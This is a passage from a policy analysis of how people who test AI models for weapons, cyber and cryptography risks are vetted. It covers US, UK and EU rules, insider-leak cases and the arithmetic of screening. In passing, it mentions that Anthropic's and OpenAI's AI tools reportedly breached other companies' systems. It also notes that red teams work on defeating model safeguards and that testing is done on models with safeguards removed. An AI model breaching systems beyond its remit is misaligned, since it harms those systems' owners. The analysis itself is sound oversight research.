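A developer that falls out with the government could lose the only people who can lawfully score its model against the real answers. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The dispute was over the company's limits on military use, not the safety tests, but an NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

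### Biology and chemistry

Biology and chemistry have no equivalent of Restricted Data. The government does classify some material, such as details of its own abandoned weapons programmes, intelligence about other countries' programmes and studies of weak points in American defences. Evaluators need a clearance to use any of it, but most of what they use comes from textbooks, journals and their own training.

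The select-agent rules govern organisms and toxins, not knowledge about them. Genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus counts as a select agent, but a computer file containing the same sequence does not. An evaluator therefore doesn't need FBI approval to ask a model how to make a listed agent. The novices in the laboratory trial of AI uplift would have needed approval only if their tasks had involved a listed agent.

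Companies' own tests show how much the law leaves uncovered. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a public account of the model's testing, Anthropic describes panels of experts and non-experts who tested the model on every stage of making a biological or chemical weapon, generally with its safeguards removed. The company also asked its STEM Fellows to try to design a new or enhanced agent capable of mass harm. Their plans had significant gaps, and raters judged them only marginally feasible.

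Anthropic published the scoring scale and the ratings. On a scale from 0 to 4, the biologists' median score for the model's help was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable expert, and another gave it 0. The testers didn't need clearances because they handled no listed agents and the questions weren't government secrets. The NNSA's specialists were doing similar tests for nuclear weapons, but the public didn't learn their scores.

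Federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction while intending that they use it in a violent federal crime or knowing that they plan to. The law punishes this after the fact and doesn't require anyone to vet evaluators beforehand.

The openness is partly deliberate. In the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting American science from journals and conferences. In 1982 the Defense Department's objections led authors to withdraw about a hundred papers from an engineering conference in San Diego. After much argument with universities, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in 1985. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, the government should classify this research if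 national security requires control, and otherwise leave it unrestricted except where a statute provides for restrictions.

NSDD-189 is still policy, and a university group that studies AI uplift on a federal grant can cite it. It helps companies much less because it explicitly excludes proprietary research, whose results a firm ordinarily keeps to itself, and most pre-release testing is proprietary.

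### Export controls

Export law covers some unclassified information. The Commerce Department controls exports of listed goods, including many pathogens, toxins and pieces of chemical equipment, and of the technology needed to develop or produce them. The State Department controls technical data about military items, including biological agents modified to make them better weapons.

If a company in Boston shows controlled technology to a Chinese employee, US law treats this as an export to China. Lawyers call it a deemed export, and the company may need a licence first. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents or people with asylum. To get a licence, the company sends the government the employee's résumé, passport details and visa status. This is vetting of a sort, but the rule applies only because of a person's foreign nationality, so it doesn't check whether Americans are trustworthy.

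Whether Commerce's biological controls require a licence depends a good deal on the person's country. The French virologist who studies Ebola would usually not need one, because France belongs to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their controls on chemical and biological exports. A Chinese colleague on the same visa might need one.

Two exemptions cover most of the material an evaluator works with. One is for published information, including anything freely available in libraries, in journals or on public websites. The other is for fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish and haven't accepted secrecy restrictions.

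A test's output is harder to classify. Suppose a model with its safeguards removed describes an unpublished method of producing a toxin, and the testers have agreed to keep their results confidential. Neither exemption clearly applies. If the method is specific enough to count as controlled technology, the company might need a licence before a foreign grader could read the transcript. Most answers presumably aren't that specific, because models mostly recombine published information. Still, the rules treat an evaluator who publishes everything more leniently than one who sensibly keeps the transcripts confidential.

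### Cyberattacks

In cybersecurity, whether a fact is classified can depend on who found it. When the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the United States, discovers a software flaw and keeps it for its own use, its knowledge of the flaw is classified. If a student or a company's AI model finds the same flaw, the 2009 order gives officials no basis for classifying the discovery. A former NSA hacker who now tests models must keep quiet about the flaws the agency kept secret, while an uncleared colleague is free to look for them.

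Other laws restrict what testers may do more than who may do the testing. Breaking into a computer without its owner's permission is a crime, so evaluators build their own targets or get consent. The Commerce Department's export rules cover some tools for creating and controlling intrusion software, but exempt sharing details of security flaws with people who will fix them.

Anthropic took advantage of this freedom in July 2026. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find two new attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and authentic. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme intended to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither threatened any system in use, and Anthropic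 published both. By October, according to one of Reuters' sources, Anthropic had paused its cryptography research at the NSA's request.

### Earlier attempts to control cryptography

The NSA had this argument with mathematicians long before AI. Until the 1970s, the agency did most serious American work on codes. Then academics began to publish, most famously Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who showed in 1976 how strangers could agree on a secret key over a public channel. The government had few ways to stop them. In 1978 it tried using the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets officials keep a patent application secret even when the invention was developed entirely privately. It imposed secrecy orders on two encryption inventions, one by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and lifted both after protests.

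The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a study group set up by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended voluntary review. Researchers would send the NSA their cryptography papers before publication and could refuse any changes it requested. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented. Some researchers cooperated for a while, but the practice faded as the field grew. Even under this scheme, the NSA reviewed manuscripts but didn't vet the people who wrote them.

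In the 1990s the dispute moved to exports. The government treated strong encryption software as a munition, and spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, whose free program PGP had spread abroad, before closing the case in 1996 without charges. Daniel Bernstein sued as a graduate student for the right to publish encryption code. A panel of appeal judges ruled for him in 1999, but the full court withdrew that opinion so that it could rehear the case. As with the hydrogen bomb article, the government backed down before a higher court settled the matter, relaxing the rules in early 2000.

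These fights left the NSA with a credibility problem. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) describes the Clipper Chip, a 1993 proposal for encryption hardware that would have given government agencies spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the Clinton administration eventually dropped the proposal. Castro adds that the Snowden leaks of 2013 revealed the NSA's secret influence over a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys, which the standards agency later withdrew. Researchers who remember this will be slow to accept the NSA's word that a finding is too dangerous to discuss.

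### The NSA's proposals of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and several technology companies announced that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than previously believed. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the flaws posed no immediate threat and didn't affect the new federal standards for quantum-resistant encryption. They had reported the flaws to the government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods.

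The flaws came to light in tests the companies run to learn what their models can do in cryptography before release. The dangerous output of a biology test is usually a plan of uncertain quality, but these tests found real weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet, and the people running the tests were the first to know.

On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much tighter control of AI-powered cryptography work (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Two anonymous sources said the agency might require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, demand a first look at any significant code-breaking result, and limit how commercial users can apply AI to find weaknesses in encryption. The NSA had already shared its proposed rules with AI companies.

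The sources also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios report published the same day, VandeHei (2026) was less certain that all three had complied. VandeHei wrote that the companies had told the NSA of unexpectedly fast progress and believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. Both reports describe a request, not a legal order, though VandeHei also says the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models.

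Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant the proposals as formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them, or how many companies and people they would cover. It is also unclear what would make cryptography work "sensitive".

The legal basis for requiring vetting is a problem because ordinary classification doesn't cover what a company finds with its own staff and its own model. The Commerce Department could tighten export controls, but those would require licences for foreign employees, not clearances for everyone. Congress could create a cryptographic version of Restricted Data, but that would invite the free-speech challenge that courts never resolved in *Progressive* or in Bernstein's case. The easiest route is probably for companies to accept the conditions in an agreement with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems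 willing. He said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

Others think the plan would fail. Security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans couldn't, since nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". Castro argues the restrictions would leave Americans more exposed, because people fix flaws in encryption only after someone finds them. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could have their own discoveries classified and be barred from reading them.

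A short period of secrecy could still help if defenders used it to replace the weak encryption, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027. But clearances are poorly suited to a short delay. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days, and even a Secret clearance takes more than twice that long on average. A researcher who applied when the rule took effect could still be waiting after Chinese models had caught up. The rule would work better for companies that already employ cleared cryptographers, or if the government allowed interim access.

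The table gives the American position in early December 2026, with the NSA's proposals in the last row.

| Domain | What triggers a legal duty | Who must have vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Access to Restricted Data, such as a classified answer key | Everyone who sees it, normally with an L or Q clearance |
| Nuclear, public information only | Nothing in advance, although a model's correct answer might be Restricted Data | Nobody before the test |
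| Biology and chemistry, information | Use of material that the government has classified | Everyone who sees it, with a clearance at the right level |
| Biology, materials | Access to a select agent | Everyone who can reach it, through the FBI's check, plus an employer's suitability assessment for Tier 1 agents |
| Any domain, controlled technology | Release to a foreign national of technology that no exemption covers | That person, through a licence application, if the rules for their country require one |
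| Cyber | Use of the government's classified tools or flaws | Everyone who sees them, with a clearance |
| Cyber, independent discoveries | Nothing based on who the finder is | Nobody |
| Cryptography with AI | Under the NSA's proposals, "sensitive" work, not yet defined | People in the AI industry who do such work, with a clearance |

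## How are evaluators vetted today?

The law lets whoever runs a test decide whether to vet the testers, unless the test involves state secrets, dangerous pathogens or controlled technology. Practice differs widely. Britain vets the government scientists who test models for chemical and biological risks to the same level as people with unsupervised access to Top Secret files. American officials have published little about whom they check. Private evaluators and the experts that companies hire work under contracts, and their employers usually decide whether to check them further.

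### The American testing centre

AI companies deal mainly with a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), renamed around the time President Trump signed an order adopting "super intelligence" as official terminology (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord*).

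On 5 May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that had not been released to the public. Developers frequently give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards so that it can test thoroughly for abilities relevant to national security. Its staff who test for weapons-related abilities therefore have some of the most sensitive access of any evaluators.

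The agreements allow for testing in classified environments, where the testers need clearances. NIST did not say how many tests were classified, or what checks it makes on staff who run the unclassified ones. Federal agencies carry out at least a basic background investigation, with fingerprints, on their employees. That is closer to the FBI's check on laboratory staff than to a Top Secret clearance.

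The centre could afford security clearances for everyone. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At current prices, Top Secret investigations for 50 people would cost about $295,000, or 3% of its annual funding.

The centre also borrows testers from other agencies. It chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which dates from November 2024 and had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* gives the founding members:

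- the Defense Department, including the NSA;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security;
- the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency.

Members develop tests together and try to draw dangerous help out of models, on subjects from nuclear security to conventional weapons.

All NSA employees must hold a Top Secret clearance, while most medical researchers at NIH don't need one. NIST has not said in its announcements whether an NIH biologist must get a clearance before joining the taskforce. If a clearance isn't required, two members could be testing the same model after very different security checks.

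### The NSA's classified benchmark

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the NSA and other agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, meaning one whose questions, scoring or thresholds are government secrets, to measure what models can do in cyberattacks. The order has no equivalent for biology or chemistry.

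The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director and several other officials. NIST's director had a consulting role in designing the scheme but isn't among the officials named for this decision. Authority over the most advanced cyber tests has moved from a standards agency to an intelligence agency.

The secrecy limits the work to cleared testers and also restricts what companies can learn about their own models. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but an uncleared engineer can receive only what officials are willing to release, such as the NNSA's list of warning signs about nuclear conversations. A company with no cleared staff might learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning which tasks put it over.

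Participating companies can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, the outside organisations that get early access. Clearing someone new takes far longer than that, so the government has to test with people it has already cleared.

The order's one condition about insiders protects companies when the government has access to their models. That access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on insider risk, as well as on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and nondisclosure. A developer that gives an unreleased model to an intelligence agency has good reason to ask who will handle it, even if those people hold clearances. The Congressional Research Service raised a related concern that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. The order doesn't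 specify the insider-risk requirements or who enforces them.

A disclaimer in the order also prevents officials from treating the section on frontier models as authority for compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models, though Congress could still create such a system. The disclaimer doesn't address whether the government may require checks on the people who test models, so the NSA's December proposal to require clearances for sensitive cryptography work doesn't contradict it.

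The administration had settled the details of the cyber tests by 3 August (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*), days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. On 4 August the White House went through the draft framework with several companies, but it had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Later that month the NSA's deputy director would not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

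The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But officials then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The public therefore can't tell what the insider-risk terms are or whether a company's staff need clearances to take part.

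Meanwhile the centre at NIST has lost some of its independence. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News). The centre's Frontier Assessment team was not hiring at the end of September (NIST, 2026).

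None of this directly changes how evaluators are vetted. But if the NSA takes over work the centre used to do, people with Top Secret clearances will do more of the testing, even without a new rule about evaluators.

### British job adverts

Vetting is easier to study in Britain because the AI Security Institute states its conditions in its job adverts. The *Expression of Interest* for its Chem Bio team, which tests models for chemical and biological risks, requires appointees to pass developed vetting, the highest British level. Applicants don't need clearance beforehand because the institute sponsors them, but staff must keep it for as long as they work there.

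The table compares this with three other adverts from the institute: *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio*, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* and *Misuse Red Team*. Everyone the institute appoints must also pass a criminal record check and the baseline standard.

| Post | Further vetting | Nationality | UK residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chem Bio team, general applications | Developed vetting | Any may be considered | 5 of the last 10 years, including 12 months in a row |
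| Chem-Bio software engineer | Security check, possibly developed vetting | British only, including dual nationals | Normally the past 5 years; about 10 for developed vetting |
| Chem-Bio research scientist | Security check, then developed vetting | Any may be considered | Normally the past 5 years; about 10 for developed vetting |
| Misuse red team | None required, but a strong preference for people eligible for the counter-terrorist check | Any may be considered | None stated |

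According to the scientist's job advert, the institute expects the Chem Bio team to work more closely with the security services over the following year than ever before. This is a likely reason why the team has the strictest conditions, since people who work with intelligence officers usually need clearances, whatever model they test. Developed vetting may therefore protect the government's secrets as much as the models' dangerous answers, so the requirement is not a reliable measure of how dangerous the institute thinks the models are.

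The red team has much lighter vetting requirements, though its members work on breaking the safeguards around dangerous abilities. Anyone who learns a reliable way past a filter can use the public model for whatever the filter was blocking, so it isn't obvious that these researchers need less checking than a chemist who grades answers. The difference may be because their work is more open. The team publishes some of its attack methods and shares findings with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

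The software engineer builds the platform on which the Chem Bio team runs its experiments, and can presumably access most of what is stored there. That justifies a strict check, but the advert gives no reason for limiting the post to British nationals when the scientist's post has no such limit. Citizenship may still be a factor in hiring the scientist, because the application form asks whether candidates are citizens of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance.

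The AI Security Institute's published residence requirements are inconsistent. Its *Careers* page lists "2+ years" of recent residence as the usual requirement for a counter-terrorist or security check, but the figure for a security check in its job adverts is five years. The page lists ten or more years for developed vetting, but general applicants to the Chem Bio team need only five of the last ten. A toxicologist who moved to London six years ago could apply to the team, but might well give up after reading the careers page.

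On the same page, the institute tells technical applicants that it can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor visas, and that some roles don't require national security vetting. Foreign researchers can therefore test models for the British government if they apply to a team whose roles don't require this vetting.

These conditions apply to the institute's employees. The scientist may also commission experiments from outside laboratories, and the red team may collaborate with companies such as the security firm Gray Swan. It is unclear from the adverts what checks those partners' staff must pass.

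### The European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves the choice of evaluators to the companies that sign it. They agree to use independent outside evaluators for their most advanced models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds nobody qualified. Evaluators qualify if they know the risk and have experience testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect any commercial secrets they see, all of which a person with a serious criminal record could do.

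The code includes background checks among its measures against insider threats. They apply to employees and contractors who could access an unreleased model's weights or the systems that control access to them. The checks suit their purpose of preventing theft of the model, but they can miss the many outside evaluators who only put questions to it.

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules on these models and also commissions tests of them. In 2025 it invited bids for work on CBRN risks. As the customer, it can require staff checks in its contracts, whatever the code requires of companies.

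### Private evaluators and hired experts

No general law requires METR, Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio (a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of virology) to screen the people who run ordinary unclassified tests. They may do so anyway, and developers can require it. RUSI's taskforce recommended personnel screening, which suggests that current screening is inconsistent at best.

The usual protection is a contract. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed its report before publication. Such an agreement mainly protects the developer's secrets. Someone who breaks it may be sued and will probably lose future work, whereas someone who leaks classified information can go to prison. The threat of a lawsuit might well deter an established organisation with a reputation to protect, but it would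 be much less of a deterrent to someone who had already decided to help with an attack.

With a staff member's consent, a private evaluator in the United States can pay a commercial agency to search court records, confirm past jobs and look at credit history. It generally can't ask the FBI to check names against the government's files on terrorism and espionage, as the bureau does for laboratories that handle select agents. An evaluator could therefore discover most serious convictions, but not that the government suspects someone who has never been charged.

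Private and government testing can also overlap. In October 2026, Scale AI, which builds tests for businesses and governments, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. It developed the benchmark with the centre at NIST under a research agreement announced in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose chemistry as the subject. DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as designing and making molecules, where the same knowledge could be used for good or harm. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them.

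Scale ran about 30 models on the benchmark. They were generally right about half the time, and the best about two thirds of the time. Even when a model recognised that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered. Scale keeps the test data private to prevent developers from training on it, not for national security reasons.

A leak of the questions alone would do little harm, because public models will attempt most of them. The reference answers are more sensitive because they include what the models got wrong. But a reviewer who could write a correct answer probably knew the chemistry before working with Scale, and vetting can't remove that knowledge. Vetting could still protect the compiled set of 600 answers and the record of where each model fails.

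Companies also hire experts directly, as Anthropic did with the biologists and chemists who rated Claude Mythos 5.1. They first check an expert's professional standing, such as whether the person really is a virologist, where they have worked and who will recommend them. These checks work fairly well against impostors but less well against a real expert who means harm, like the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

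Trial participants go through the least. Amazon's check on its volunteers' schooling, for example, had nothing to do with whether they were trustworthy.

### Cleared, under contract, or unchecked

The table sets out what the public record shows about each group. The third column gives the minimum, and an employer may do more.

| Who tests | What they may handle | Check on the person |
|---|---|---|
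| NNSA nuclear specialists | Classified answers and a developer's model | Clearance |
| NSA staff on the cyber benchmark | Classified questions and covered frontier models | Clearance |
| CAISSI staff and testers from other agencies | Models with reduced or removed safeguards | Clearance for classified tests; otherwise at least the basic federal investigation |
| UK institute, Chem Bio team | Dangerous chemistry and biology tests, early access to models | Security check or developed vetting |
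| UK institute, misuse red team | Methods for defeating safeguards | Baseline standard and a criminal record check |
| Private evaluators | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | Contract; screening depends on the firm and the developer |
| Experts whom companies hire | Unreleased models, often without safeguards | Contract and professional standing |
| Volunteers in uplift trials | Models with some or all filters off, or an unreleased model | Whatever the study needs, such as proof of schooling |

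The strictness of the check depends more on who employs the tester than on what the tester can access. A biologist at the British institute may spend months passing developed vetting before questioning a model, while a consultant questions the same model after signing a contract. Some of this difference is reasonable, because the biologist may also see intelligence reports that the consultant never will, but it is harder to justify for access to the model itself. Someone who wanted a model with its safeguards removed would do better to approach the consultant, and the government's vetting would not stop them.

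Claude Mythos Preview reportedly leaked through the login of someone who worked for a contractor. This single case can't show that cleared government testers are safer, because there are probably far fewer of them, and a government that lost control of a model in a classified test would have strong reasons to keep that secret.

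## Does vetting stop insiders from leaking or misusing dangerous knowledge?

There are five ways vetting might stop people from misusing their access. A check may screen them out before they start, and the prospect of one may discourage them from applying. Those who get a clearance sign an agreement and may face prison if they break it. Continuous checks may reveal problems with someone who passed years ago. A record of who opened what helps investigators find a leaker, which may deter others.

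Nobody can count the leaks that vetting prevented, so most of the evidence comes from its failures. These give a biased picture of the whole system, but they show where it broke down.

### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations, killing five people and making 17 others ill. After seven years the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), scientists traced the spores to a flask that Ivins had created and looked after, and investigators ruled out everyone else who had access to it. They also pointed to the hours he spent in the laboratory just before each posting. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing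 charges, so the case never went to trial.

Outside scientists thought the government had overstated part of its case. The FBI had asked the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US National Academies, to review its laboratory work. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic results were consistent with the FBI's account but did not prove it, because the same mutations might have arisen independently in other samples. It also found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the sender needed, or whether the work took a few days or several months. It took no view on Ivins's guilt. The FBI replied that it had relied on traditional detective work as well as science, The Washington Times (2011) reported.

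A second panel assumed the FBI was right about Ivins and asked how he had kept his job. In 2009, at the Justice Department's request, a federal judge authorised its members to study his sealed psychiatric records. The panel concluded that his mental illness began before the Army hired him in 1980, and that it would have disqualified him from a Secret clearance, and so from access to anthrax, if anyone had looked into it.

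Investigators and colleagues had access to warning signs about Ivins. *Panel*, a 2011 Associated Press story published by CBS News, reports that he left his psychiatric history off his annual medical forms but gave investigators the name of a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before he was hired. He also signed several waivers that let them read his records. They never interviewed the psychiatrist or read her file. In his last months at the laboratory, many colleagues watched him deteriorate and saw a black eye from a drunken fall, but did not report any of it. The military gave him a clearance in September 2004, three years after the anthrax letters.

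According to the panel, both exclusion and early warning failed because people didn't follow up on the information they already had. The panel recommended that the military require medical waivers from everyone seeking or keeping a clearance and train investigators to pursue signs of mental illness.

I would be more impressed by this if warning signs were hard to find in the file of a man one already believes guilty.

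The panel's chairman had advised the FBI on the same investigation, and a commentary in The Hospitalist warned that such double roles can bias a psychiatrist's opinion. More importantly, the panel studied one man, so its findings don't show how many laboratory workers with similar histories never harmed anybody. An employer would need to know that before excluding them all. No panel member believed that a "bioterrorist profile" exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

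The FBI's check on laboratory staff, which Congress created after the anthrax letters, would probably not have caught him either. It disqualifies people whom a court has committed to a mental institution, not those who see a psychiatrist by choice. He presumably passed it, since he kept his access to anthrax until November 2007.

The investigation also shows how innocent facts can make someone a suspect. In August 2002 the public learned that the FBI was interested in Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same laboratory until 1999. He had had access to the strain of anthrax used in the attacks, he seemed to know how an attack by post would work, and in 2001 he had filled several prescriptions for the antibiotic that treats inhaled anthrax. But he was taking it for a persistent infection, and people in biodefence often wrote scenarios of such attacks for training. Years of looking into his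 character did not settle whether he was responsible, and investigators eventually excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms that held Ivins's flask.

### Two people with Top Secret clearances

Jack Teixeira worked on computer systems for his Massachusetts Air National Guard unit and held a Top Secret clearance when he leaked hundreds of classified documents on Discord, a chat platform. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year prison sentence.

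*USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the Air Force inspector general's finding that some of Jack Teixeira's colleagues knew of as many as four separate troubling incidents, and a smaller number knew most of the story. The inspector general blamed the leak partly on unit members who deliberately failed to report their concerns (Benjamin, 2023, *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks*). Automated vetting would have been little help, because it searches criminal and financial records, and these incidents were not in them.

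Afterwards the Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and relieved the wing's commander, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). The Air Force gave the intelligence group's mission to other units and, MeriTalk reported, set out steps to tighten access to classified data. These changes deal with supervision and access, which seems right, since investigators had no obvious reason to refuse the leaker a clearance other than his youth and some trouble at school.

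Nathan Laatsch tried to leak classified information even though he was an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, which looks for people who do that. In March 2025 he emailed what he took to be a friendly foreign government, complained about the Trump administration and offered it secrets. The FBI received a tip, and an agent replied posing as the foreign government, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*. Laatsch copied classified material by hand, as JNS reported, and left it at an agreed spot. The FBI arrested him that May, and he pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026 (ALXnow, *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*).

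He had joined the agency in 2019, and a background investigator could not have found in his file the anger he expressed six years later. The threat of prison didn't stop him, though he must have understood it better than most. Copying by hand also evades detection by any system that looks for unusual downloads. An evaluator could copy a model's answer by hand or remember it.

Neither case shows that clearances are useless. A Defense Department study found only about 170 Americans who committed espionage between 1947 and 2007, fewer than three a year, while millions held clearances. That could mean vetting works well, very few people want to spy, or many spies were never caught. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations because there is no comparable group of unvetted people with the same access.

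The same study suggests that screeners may be looking for motives that were more typical of earlier spies. Money was the only motive for 74% of those who began spying in the 1980s but for 7% of those who began from 1990 onwards, according to the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009). Divided loyalties became the most common sole motive, at 57%, although money still played a part in many cases. However, the later percentages describe only about 14 people, since the 7% was one person.

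### The polygraph and the problem of rare spies

A polygraph measures heart rate, breathing and similar responses while an examiner asks questions, and several American agencies use it to screen staff. The Department of Energy asked for a scientific review of the polygraph after a spying scare at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) drew on 57 studies, nearly all of them about specific incidents such as mock crimes. In those studies the polygraph did much better than chance but was far from perfect. The committee expected it to do worse in screening, where the examiner is not asking about a particular event and the employee may not be sure what counts as a truthful answer.

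The committee illustrated this with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the research supports. On this scale, 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect accuracy. An agency can choose how suspicious a reading must be before someone fails.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail | Loyal staff who pass |
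|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Strict, to avoid false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

At the sensitive setting, only one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. At the strict setting, one in 20 is, but eight spies pass and return to work. No setting avoids the problem. With 999 loyal employees for every spy, even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

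Doctors also screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a better test for anyone who comes up positive. There is no such follow-up test for the polygraph. The committee concluded that federal agencies shouldn't rely on it for screening, and that if they used it at all, a bad result should only prompt an investigation.

The committee did think the polygraph might deter some spies and prompt some confessions. This benefit depends on people believing that the machine works, so it is weaker among those who have read the committee's report. Officials who share the belief may relax other precautions, which would leave an agency worse off. The Energy Department later cut the number of employees covered by its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

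### An illustration with 2,000 evaluators

The same arithmetic applies to background checks, psychological tests and any other screening method. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2 of 2,000 evaluators are malicious, and that a screen catches half of the malicious ones and wrongly fails 5% of the rest.

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the screen | 1 | about 100 | about 101 |
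| Passes the screen | 1 | about 1,898 | about 1,899 |
| Total | 2 | 1,998 | 2,000 |

The screen finds one malicious evaluator and excludes about 100 honest ones. The malicious share of the group falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,900. Halving the risk is worth something, but the group still includes a malicious person, who has now passed vetting and so appears trustworthy.

Even if the screen caught both malicious people, it would still fail 100 honest evaluators. The number of malicious evaluators makes more difference. With 20 of them, the screen would find 10 and wrongly exclude 99 other people. Nobody knows the real number, and malicious people could be more common among evaluators than among civil servants if they seek out this work.

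The illustration also makes vetting look more effective than it would be against an organised group, because it treats each applicant as a separate case. A group whose first applicant fails can send someone else. If each member has an independent 50% chance of passing, a group that sends two applicants has a 75% chance of getting at least one through.

An employer could follow the polygraph committee's advice and investigate the 101 people who fail instead of rejecting them. Top Secret investigations for all of them would cost about $595,000 at current American prices. This would save many of the honest people from rejection, provided that a deeper investigation can distinguish them from the dishonest ones.

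### What two expert groups concluded in 2009

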